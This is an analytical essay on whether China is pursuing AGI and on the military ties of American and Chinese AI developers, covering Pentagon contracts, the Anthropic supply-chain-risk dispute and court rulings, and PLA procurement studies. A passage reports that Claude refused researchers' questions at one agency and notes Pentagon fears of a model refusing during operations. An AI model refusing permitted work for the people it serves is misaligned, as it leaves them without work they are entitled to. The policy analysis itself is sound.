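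One of those other routes is embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world through robots, drones or vehicles. *China's Embodied AI* (Chang, Weber and Chou, 2025) finds that China is pursuing it for commercial reasons as well as for AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a project in Wuhan that involves the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the telecoms company Huawei and a local development zone, with a national rollout to follow. CSET expects the project to help with scientific discovery, production, commerce and the supervision of society. All of these would be worth funding even if nobody believed in AGI, so a subsidy for robots is weak evidence of a national AGI project.

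Nobody outside the Chinese government seems to know how much it spends on AGI. William Hannas of CSET told The Washington Times (2025) that 30% to 40% of state spending on AGI may go to routes other than large language models. He based this on the number of funding items he had seen in government documents. But a count of items treats a small grant the same as a supercomputer, and a percentage doesn't show the total. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* calls itself a "one-shot" study and warns that the United States and its allies can't yet gather information at the level of detail they need.

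The evidence about companies is much clearer. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview, "Our destination is AGI". The newsletter High Capacity notes that he used the English acronym in a Chinese sentence, so the term was his own and not a translator's. The heads of Zhipu, Moonshot AI and MiniMax have also spoken of AGI as their aim, and Moonshot's founder chose the company's name with it in mind. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, calls AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Such statements can help founders attract investors and ambitious engineers, but that is also true in the United States, where few people doubt that OpenAI wants to build AGI.

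Statements like Wu's are evidence of Alibaba's ambitions, but Jamestown also takes them as a sign that the party-state now considers AGI attainable and necessary. That doesn't follow, because Beijing can have other reasons for letting the company pursue those ambitions, including jobs, exports and national pride.

American claims that China is racing to AGI usually come with less evidence than this. Jacob Helberg's statement to Reuters in 2024 went beyond the commission report he was promoting. In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel writes that the competition for AI dominance is "unavoidably already underway" and urges the United States to extend its lead as far as it can. He makes a serious case that the two countries compete over military AI, surveillance and genetics, but says little about Chinese work on AGI, which he sets aside as more theoretical.

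### The case that the race is mostly American

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge University, argues the opposite in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He says the story of a US-China race to AGI is largely a Western one, and that the real race is between American companies. He mainly disputes who is racing, and accepts that AI could one day give the leading country a lasting advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a passage in which he calls this plausible.

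American companies helped to spread the story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, placed in The Washington Post the day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Wang's message to Trump was that "America Must Win the AI War". He had a commercial interest in saying so, which is a reason to check the claim but doesn't show that it is false.

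Several China specialists have examined whether the country is racing to build AGI and concluded that it is not. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes a similar point about Chinese companies, describing them as "playing a different game" from their American rivals. The Wire China reports no signs of a major investment in a Manhattan-style project for AGI. It also points to a 2025 law that promises private businesses stronger protection, which suggests that the state was loosening its control at the time.

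Chan's statement is hard to reconcile with the five-year plan, which makes exploring routes to AGI an official task. A more careful version would be that AGI isn't the main goal. Brookings also acknowledges that Chinese companies are rushing to build world-class models, and the leaders of at least five say they want AGI or something beyond it. The evidence on companies therefore goes against Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim. DeepSeek, Moonshot and the others have the same goal as OpenAI and Anthropic, but less computing power.

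His claims about the Chinese state are better supported. A race requires both sides to want to reach the same goal first and to believe that coming second would do them serious harm. Xi plainly thinks that falling behind in AI would harm China, and his policy on chips fits that belief. Nothing in the official texts from 2017 to 2026 shows that he thinks the same about AGI in particular.

In his August 2026 report for CNAS, Jacob Stokes considers four interpretations of how far China is pursuing AGI and concludes that the reality is "a messy and still-developing mix" of all four. In his view, AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it isn't the guiding aim of China's AI community in the way it is in Silicon Valley, and it might never be.

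This seems right, and it helps to explain why both camps can cite good evidence. The Chinese state funds some AGI research, allows private companies to pursue AGI, and has included the idea, in cautious words, in a national plan. It has many targets for AI adoption and output, but has published no deadline, budget or military doctrine for AGI. Beijing clearly believes that AI in general brings economic and military strength. It may also hold the belief about AGI that the second premise requires, but this is unproven, and a secret programme would leave few traces in the documents that both camps rely on.

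### How Chinese writers describe the rivalry

Chinese views on AGI vary. American Affairs describes supporters of embodied AI who doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI and expect more from robots and self-driving cars that learn from experience. It considers policy to be influenced more by the view that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese entrepreneur, popularised this view in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. People who hold it would probably care more about spreading AI throughout the country than about who builds the most powerful model.

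State media usually present the race as an American idea. In September 2026 the state magazine Beijing Review published *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, in which the Brazilian social scientist Edemilson Paraná (2026) argues that the language of a race "is not politically neutral", because American companies use it to argue for new data centres and lighter regulation. He accepts that the technological rivalry is real and compares it to a security dilemma, in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance and Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs more restrictions. He wants regular talks about AI incidents and human control. His argument resembles Ó hÉigeartaigh's in some respects. Its appearance in a state magazine suggests that Beijing finds it useful, whether or not it is correct.

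Scholars at Tsinghua University's security centre take a similar view. In a collection of essays by Xiao, Lu and colleagues, Xiao Qian argues that if the United States and China see AI only as a rivalry, they may overlook AI safety as one of the few areas where they can still work together. Lu Chuanying's essay compares the two countries' paths to AGI.

Jamestown reads Chinese policy on AI agents as AGI policy, and Lu does much the same with American policy. Writing for China-US Focus, he describes Trump's 2019 executive order on AI as part of an American strategy for leadership "in the AGI domain". That order was about AI generally, and few officials in Washington were talking about AGI at the time. If officials in each capital rely on analysis like this, both governments could come to believe they are in a race to AGI before either has decided to pursue one.

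### What a change of course would look like

A central budget for one very large model, or an order moving researchers from competing companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba into a single team, would be much stronger evidence that Beijing had changed its mind than new slogans about national mobilisation. Slogans would not be enough because the 2017 plan already listed concentrating resources on major AI projects among its four principles, alongside a leading role for the market, according to DataGovHub's *China AI Strategy*.

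Pooled computing power is a more ambiguous sign, because the city of Beijing was already calling for it in 2023. A local government that combines spare capacity from several cloud companies and rents it to start-ups is running a public service. A state that takes the same capacity for one training run is doing something very different. The computing figures from the USCC's staff paper give an idea of the scale involved:

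(5 × 10^26) / (1.5 × 10^25) ≈ 33.

A Chinese training run as large as the one for xAI's Grok 4 would need about 33 times the computing that went into Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Because American chips are in short supply, several companies or state computing centres might have to combine their hardware. Their customers would probably notice higher prices or long waits.

If Beijing told the leading companies to stop publishing their model weights, that would be another possible sign of a state AGI project. Xi has repeatedly praised open-source AI, and Chinese developers have gained users around the world by publishing their weights, so a ban would give up some of that influence. Officials might impose one simply because they feared that criminals would misuse the models. But if the ban came together with a large shared training run that had no commercial customer, a state project to build AGI would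 be the most likely explanation.

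## Military ties of the American AGI developers

In the 2020 survey, neither OpenAI nor Google's DeepMind had a known military tie, but by 2026 the Pentagon was using models from OpenAI and Google. This is direct evidence on the third premise of the militarisation argument, that governments can obtain or control what AGI projects build. The Pentagon found in its dispute with Anthropic that obtaining a model is much easier than controlling the company that makes it.

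### How the companies changed their rules

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models. That month the company replaced the ban with a narrower one on harming people or developing weapons, which allowed other military uses. It also said it was already working with DARPA on cybersecurity tools. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril to improve defences against drones.

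Meta's terms for its open-weight Llama models, which came before Muse, also banned military use. On 4 November 2024 Meta made an exception for American defence and security agencies and for contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Anyone could already download the weights, so the exception mattered most to contractors that wanted to comply with the licence.

Google gave up the best-known pledge against military AI work. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments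 with shared values should work together on goals including national security.

Anthropic presents itself as a safety-focused company, but it moved into classified work before its rivals. In June 2024 it made exceptions to its rules so that selected agencies could use Claude for tasks such as foreign intelligence analysis, though it kept its ban on designing or using weapons. That November it announced that Palantir and Amazon's cloud service would offer Claude on classified networks. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, describes Anthropic as the first advanced AI company to have its tools in agencies doing classified work. In June 2025 the company announced Claude Gov, a set of models built for national security customers and less likely to refuse when handling classified material. This is already level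 3 on the five-level scale, which covers tailored models or access on the state's terms.

No public evidence suggests that the government ordered any of these changes. The companies wanted customers, and some of their leaders also thought democracies needed the technology to defend themselves.

### The 2025 agreements and the AI Acceleration Strategy

On 16 June 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, to prototype frontier AI for warfighting and administration. On 14 July it announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each also worth up to $200 million, to develop AI agents for a range of military tasks. The companies may receive far less than these maximums. At signing, the Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI, about 1% of the maximum.

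The most visible result was GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. By the end of August 2026, it also offered versions of ChatGPT and Grok tuned for government use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports mixed accounts from officials who used the platform. One refused to look at any work from their team that hadn't been through an AI model at least once. Another complained that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents or connect a model to an inbox, and said they could do in 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer what took four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that some military staff could buy more useful AI for themselves than they had at work.

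Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy on 9 January 2026. It set up seven priority projects, including ones on drone swarms and on AI agents for managing battles, and called for new frontier models to reach military users within 30 days of their public release. It also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. A company that signed such a contract could no longer forbid lawful uses of its services.

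### What the models did in military operations

American forces had probably already used Claude in a military operation by then. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, cites an Al Jazeera report that they used it in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Claude's role in the operation is unclear.

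More detail is available on Claude's use in the war with Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir operates. According to the BBC's sources, as summarised in *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, analysts used Maven to go through satellite images and drone footage. The data then went to Claude and other large language models, which helped identify possible military targets. The technology also helped analysts prepare one-page reports for their superiors.

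These sources are mostly anonymous, but they include former defence officials and contractors who worked closely with the Pentagon on AI. CNBC has also reported that Claude supported operations against Iran, so the basic claim seems fairly reliable. The accounts describe a model that helped analysts find targets but did not fire weapons itself. A wrong answer could still lead to an attack on the wrong building.

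### The dispute over permitted uses

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. They disagreed over whether a supplier could limit lawful military uses. Neither side claimed that Anthropic had refused all military work.

In a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that Anthropic's terms also ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The first claim is hard to accept given Claude's use in Maven. The second has more support, since Anthropic kept its ban on weapons design when it relaxed its rules for government in 2024.

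In late February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would exclude the company from defence work. It also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to try to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security.

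Anthropic did not give way. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and Hegseth announced the designation and gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government did not invoke the Defense Production Act.

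Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced it would put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Google and xAI also signed contracts with the Pentagon during the dispute. OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes these limits from principles the company published on 8 July.

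On paper, OpenAI's limits are at least as broad as the two that led the Pentagon to blacklist Anthropic. The Pentagon probably accepted them because of how OpenAI wrote them. The contract wording that OpenAI published in February allowed all lawful purposes, and banned the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI said that the contract referred to those rules as they stood then, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit later by changing its policy. But the limit still came from the government's own rules, whereas Anthropic wanted one that applied even to uses that the law and the Pentagon allowed.

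### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the first designation and permanently blocked it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system. Lin also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

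In the second case, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the relevant law, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, add unwanted functions or otherwise manipulate it. The majority decided that this person need not have hostile intentions, while the dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

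According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the main evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible Pentagon operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority had to decide only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it interpreted unclear parts of the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

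According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, and Anthropic had resolved the refusals. The majority still considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. OpenAI, Google and xAI also train their models and can update them, so this alone cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. The majority concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements on AI safety. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about the government's motive from the same basic facts.

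The Pentagon also failed to follow the procedure the law requires before an exclusion, but the majority treated this as a harmless error. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, objected in a brief on 20 October that the Pentagon had decided first and found reasons afterwards. The announcement came four days before the formal determination, which supports their account of the order of events but doesn't show that the security concern was insincere.

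Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can order its contractors to remove Claude from their defence work, but they need not do so until a contracting officer tells them in writing.

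### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon missed Hegseth's six-month deadline for removing Claude. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the work on Maven had moved "months ago". He added that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both.

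After the appeals court's ruling, a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC's sources said that Claude was still in use a week earlier for intelligence work and operations against Iran, and that staff had used Anthropic's tools throughout the dispute. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's account unless the remaining 10% included important wartime work. Michael had a reason to make the change look easy, and some of the sources were contractors, who may have had reasons to overstate its difficulty.

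Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former defence official, told the BBC that such models are not "plug and play" and can be painful to remove once an organisation has integrated them. Michael thought relying on a single model had been a mistake, and wants the Pentagon to have several. This would protect it if one supplier fell behind and reduce the bargaining power of any company that objected to a particular use.

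In the CNBC interview on 20 November, Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or supply chain work, which does not rule out other uses. In May he had called Anthropic's cyber model Mythos a "separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. On 1 December Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available on Amazon's cloud for American government work. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that public-sector cybersecurity teams vetted by Anthropic can use it, and that approved customers can use it with data covered by American arms export rules.

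Some participants in the earlier pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. Anthropic did not publish how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed. Still, the figure helps explain why one part of the government might want Anthropic's best cyber model while another was removing Claude from its networks.

### How much power a company has to refuse

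Anthropic kept both of its limits and continued to grow. It had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. On 19 November, while the designation was still in force, it raised $81.3 billion in its stock market debut. That growth made the Pentagon's money much less important to the company. The $200 million ceiling of its 2025 agreement, as a share of half a year's revenue, fell from

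200 / 1,160 ≈ 17%

in the first half of 2025 to

200 / 16,300 ≈ 1.2%

in the first half of 2026. A start-up that depended on government contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

Anthropic says that the exclusion that followed its refusal still cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation, though no court has confirmed the amount. Lost government sales alone are unlikely to explain a loss that large. A defence contractor, for example, might stop using Claude altogether because that is easier than keeping it out of Pentagon work. The government's influence over a developer can therefore be much greater than its share of the developer's sales.

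Other companies will have noticed the ruling. Anthropic has told the appeals court that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Varona (2026) in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the government could use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The Pentagon has a reasonable case for not depending on software that might refuse an order in battle, but it could have acted on that concern by ending its own contract. The designation also stopped contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

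Anthropic's refusal did not keep frontier AI from the uses the company objected to, because the Pentagon had three other suppliers. Claude itself was still used in a war. An agreement among all the leading developers might have had more effect, but OpenAI announced its own contract the day Trump acted against Anthropic.

The case also provides only limited evidence of what the government would do if it had no alternative. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because other models were good enough. If one company were far ahead and refused to supply its model, exclusion would hurt the Pentagon more than the company. The government would then have more reason to use the Defense Production Act. Nobody knows whether the courts would let the government use the Act to remove a model's restrictions.

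### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones, robots and AI through the armed forces. It would be the twelfth combatant command and the first since Space Command in 2019. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) describes it as part of a shift from expensive conventional weapons to cheaper autonomous ones, which have proved decisive in recent wars.

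Combatant commands normally run operations, while the army, navy and other services train and equip the troops. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) reports that the new command would have "service-like authorities", so it could probably buy and develop equipment too. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Xinhua adds that the Pentagon wants to triple spending on autonomous warfare and has requested $74 billion for drones and defences against them. The request is more than 90 times the combined ceiling of the four 2025 agreements with AI developers.

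The Pentagon plans to launch the Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 and needs the approval of Congress, according to From the Trenches World Report's *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command' To Leverage 'Super Intelligence'*. Interim leaders Owen West and Navy SEAL Max Strasiser will guide it in its first year, according to Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command*. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component.

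In his speech, Hegseth gave "superintelligence" as one reason for the spread of cheap precision weapons. He was probably following the order on the term that Trump had issued the day before and meant AI in general, since the drones used in Ukraine do not need superintelligence. The speech is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon wants AI in many of its weapons, but not that it plans to build AGI or take over a company that does.

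The command could still strain the limits in developers' contracts. A small model on board a drone can steer it without a radio link that the enemy might jam. A frontier model would be more useful for planning the attack and dividing targets among hundreds of drones. OpenAI's contracts rule out using its models to direct autonomous weapons, but it isn't obvious whether writing such a plan counts as directing them. If the Pentagon and OpenAI disagree, the Pentagon could use Grok or Gemini instead.

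xAI's owner, Elon Musk, also has a say in what the Pentagon may want. He will co-lead Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of the future of warfare, with Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, and the politician Newt Gingrich. Both Musk and Luckey have companies that could sell the Pentagon what the study recommends.

### Where the developers stand on the five levels

By December 2026, three of the five main American developers were supplying the Pentagon with tailored models or special access (level 3). Anthropic had done so earlier but had since lost most of that work.

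| Developer | Main military ties | Level in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT on Maven and GenAI.mil, contract for classified work | 3 |
| Google | Gemini on GenAI.mil, tests on classified systems | 3 |
| xAI | Grok on Maven and GenAI.mil | 3 |
| Anthropic | Claude in Maven until 2026, now excluded from Pentagon work | Formerly 3, now unclear |
| Meta | Llama open to defence agencies and contractors | 2, with some features of 3 |

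Meta is a borderline case. Its military users received special permission, which points to level 3, but they could use the same weights as everyone else. Anthropic is hard to place because Michael's description does not rule out some remaining use. Its cyber model is also available to public-sector teams, some of which could do defence-related work.

The military share of revenue seems to be very small. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government agency contracts provide less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The figure includes civilian agencies, so the military share must be lower, though it might have been higher without the dispute. For Google's parent company, $200 million would be less than 0.1% of annual revenue even if the Pentagon spent the full amount in one year. Later contracts for classified work could be larger, but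 they would have to be many times larger to provide a substantial part of any of these companies' income.

People also move between the companies and the armed forces. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's strategic work on national security, was previously deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary. In June 2025 the US Army made senior executives from OpenAI and Meta part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it on technology. These ties probably make it easier for the Pentagon to persuade the companies to do what it wants, but they don't give it authority over research.

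No American developer is known to be at level 4, state direction. The government came closest in June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the most capable models in the world. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, including those in the United States, to be sure of complying. It restored them after the department lifted the restrictions.

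The government used its considerable power to stop a model from being sold, and it did so without owning any part of the company. That power did not extend to choosing what a developer trains next. Anthropic continued to decide its own research, and the Pentagon still could not get the contract it wanted.

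## Military ties of the Chinese AGI developers

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and then sued it. No Chinese developer has publicly challenged the PLA in a similar way, and a common explanation is that Chinese companies have no choice. According to a 2026 article in The Cipher Brief, "China can put its tech sector to work for its military tomorrow." If so, the assumption that governments can obtain or control what AGI projects build is much more likely to hold for China than for the United States. The PLA publishes some of its purchasing documents, which allow a partial test of this explanation.

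### Military-civil fusion on paper

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, people and money between civilian and military bodies. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), traces its origins to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007. Xi Jinping has made it central to his defence policy, and wants the PLA to draw on civilian technology and the arms makers to face more competition. Beijing now uses the phrase less often in public, but McFaul and colleagues think the policy's goals are the same.

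In 2017 Xi set up a party commission for the policy and chaired it himself. Several government bodies with ordinary civilian duties also take part. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates industry and oversees the "Seven Sons of National Defence", universities that work closely with the PLA. SASAC, a commission under the State Council, owns the big state companies on the government's behalf, and the agency SASTIND manages the defence industry.

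Chinese law also obliges companies to help the state. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The National Security Law of 2015 requires them to give necessary help to the security agencies and the armed forces. OODA Loop notes that companies must also hand over data when the government asks for it.

A company would find it hard to refuse an order under these laws. But adapting a frontier model to a military command system takes far more work than answering a request for data. It requires engineers, chips and months of testing, which a legal duty to help doesn't provide.

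### Intelligentised warfare

The PLA is preparing for what it calls "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI shapes how an army senses, decides and acts. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes it as the third stage of modernisation, after machines and then networks and data. For example, a satellite might detect a ship, and software would combine the image with radar and radio signals to identify it. A decision-support system would then suggest which missile unit should fire, and the commander could act before the ship had moved far.

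The PLA would use what it calls system destruction warfare to paralyse an enemy by hitting its communications, sensors and command posts, with AI helping to find the weak points. According to Probasco and colleagues, the Pentagon considers this China's likely "principal theory guiding its way of war". The Pentagon is assessing a rival and uses the Chinese threat to justify its budget, but the PLA's purchasing documents show similar priorities.

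The PLA also hopes that decision-support systems will make up for weaknesses it sees in its officers. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns in a VOA article that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Trump and Xi reached an understanding in November 2026 that humans must always take part in such decisions, which is meant to address this problem.

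Little of this requires AGI. An earlier CSET study found PLA units working on underwater drones and surveillance. It also suggested that the PLA might put AI on board its vehicles because its networks are vulnerable. A small model would be enough for this onboard use.

### What the PLA bought, and from whom

The best public evidence on the PLA's suppliers is McFaul and colleagues' collection of 2,857 AI-related contract award notices, which the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They identified the notices using a list of Chinese keywords and an OpenAI model, and a person resolved disagreements between the two. They define "AI-related" broadly, to include drones, data processing and virtual-reality training as well as language models. The collection contains no classified contracts and is missing some notices from early 2023.

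Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that give a value total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. The PLA published 1,249 of these notices between May and December 2024, about 20% more than the 1,039 it published in the same months of 2023 (the study's text gives 16%).

McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. They sorted them into state-owned companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that don't report any state ownership. The contracts with published values divide as follows:

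| Type of supplier | Total value | Share of value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,000 |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,000 |

The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but the state-owned companies got most of the money. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military radars and drones, won 90 contracts. Military-civil fusion may therefore have brought in many new suppliers without displacing the old ones. McFaul and colleagues say they can't tell whether the policy caused the change.

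Some of the new suppliers are also less independent of the state than they look. Sichuan Tengden sold the PLA's Rocket Force the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, in one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapon. But the company's founder had been deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute, and two provincial-level governments invested in it.

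iFlytek Digital was the most successful nontraditional vendor, with 20 contracts, including one for a speech translation system and one for decision support. It was once a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech recognition company that has worked on state surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in 2021, but iFlytek executives were behind the new ownership group. Although iFlytek Digital isn't one of the main AGI developers, it is at level 3 on the five-level scale, with OpenAI, Google and xAI, because it has built custom systems for the PLA.

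DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and Baidu aren't among the suppliers that McFaul and colleagues describe. The study doesn't classify the more than 1,000 organisations that won a single contract, so the four companies could be among those. A contractor can also build a system on an open model without naming the model's developer in the contract notice.

Universities provide a closer link to AGI research. Tsinghua University, a partner in the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, won seven PLA contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. As a large university, Tsinghua could do this work without involving the institute.

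### What the PLA asked for

Contract awards identify the sellers, but requests for proposals give a better idea of what the PLA wants. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years and read a large share of them. The PLA asked for tools to detect American ships and submarines, counter American space systems, and produce and detect deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict unrest and political tension from news and social media.

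The PLA's requests mostly had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is experimenting widely and trying to attract companies that haven't worked for it before. However, the requests don't show whether anyone delivered a working product. Outsiders also can't easily check the study's quotations, because the original documents are no longer online and the study doesn't cite them individually due to their sensitivity.

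Reuters found a similar pattern in hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, some of them on target recognition and battlefield decision support. It could not establish whether all the products existed.

### Llama and DeepSeek in the PLA

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. Meta replied that the PLA had no permission to use its models, but it had no practical way to prevent this because anyone could download the weights. The PLA's use of a model, whether American or Chinese, is not enough to show that the developer works for the PLA.

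The PLA's interest in DeepSeek is well documented. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports a PLA request for a DeepSeek model for propaganda and "psychological attack" systems. The Cipher Brief cites an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, that links DeepSeek to the modernisation of the PLA's healthcare system. The PLA could have used downloaded weights for both.

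In June 2025, a senior American official made the stronger accusation that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. The official also said that the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers. Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China’s military, evading export controls* quotes the official as saying that DeepSeek's help "goes above and beyond open-source access".

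If DeepSeek did provide these services, it belongs at level 3. But Reuters could not verify the procurement records, and the number of times they mention DeepSeek is weak evidence, because any PLA unit that wants software built on DeepSeek's model has to name the company. A contract signed by DeepSeek, or an account of its engineers working at a PLA institute, would be much stronger evidence. The official's claim about services may rest on intelligence of this kind, but the United States has not published any.

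### The American lists

In June 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of "Chinese military companies" under Section 1260H of the 2021 defence act. Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China’s Military* (2026) describes an earlier version that the Pentagon posted in February and withdrew within minutes. Tencent has been on the list since 2025 and wants to be removed, according to Fortune (2026). Tang's *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026) counts 188 entries on the list. A listed company faces no formal sanctions, but it can't win Pentagon contracts, and from 2027 the Pentagon can't buy its products through third parties either.

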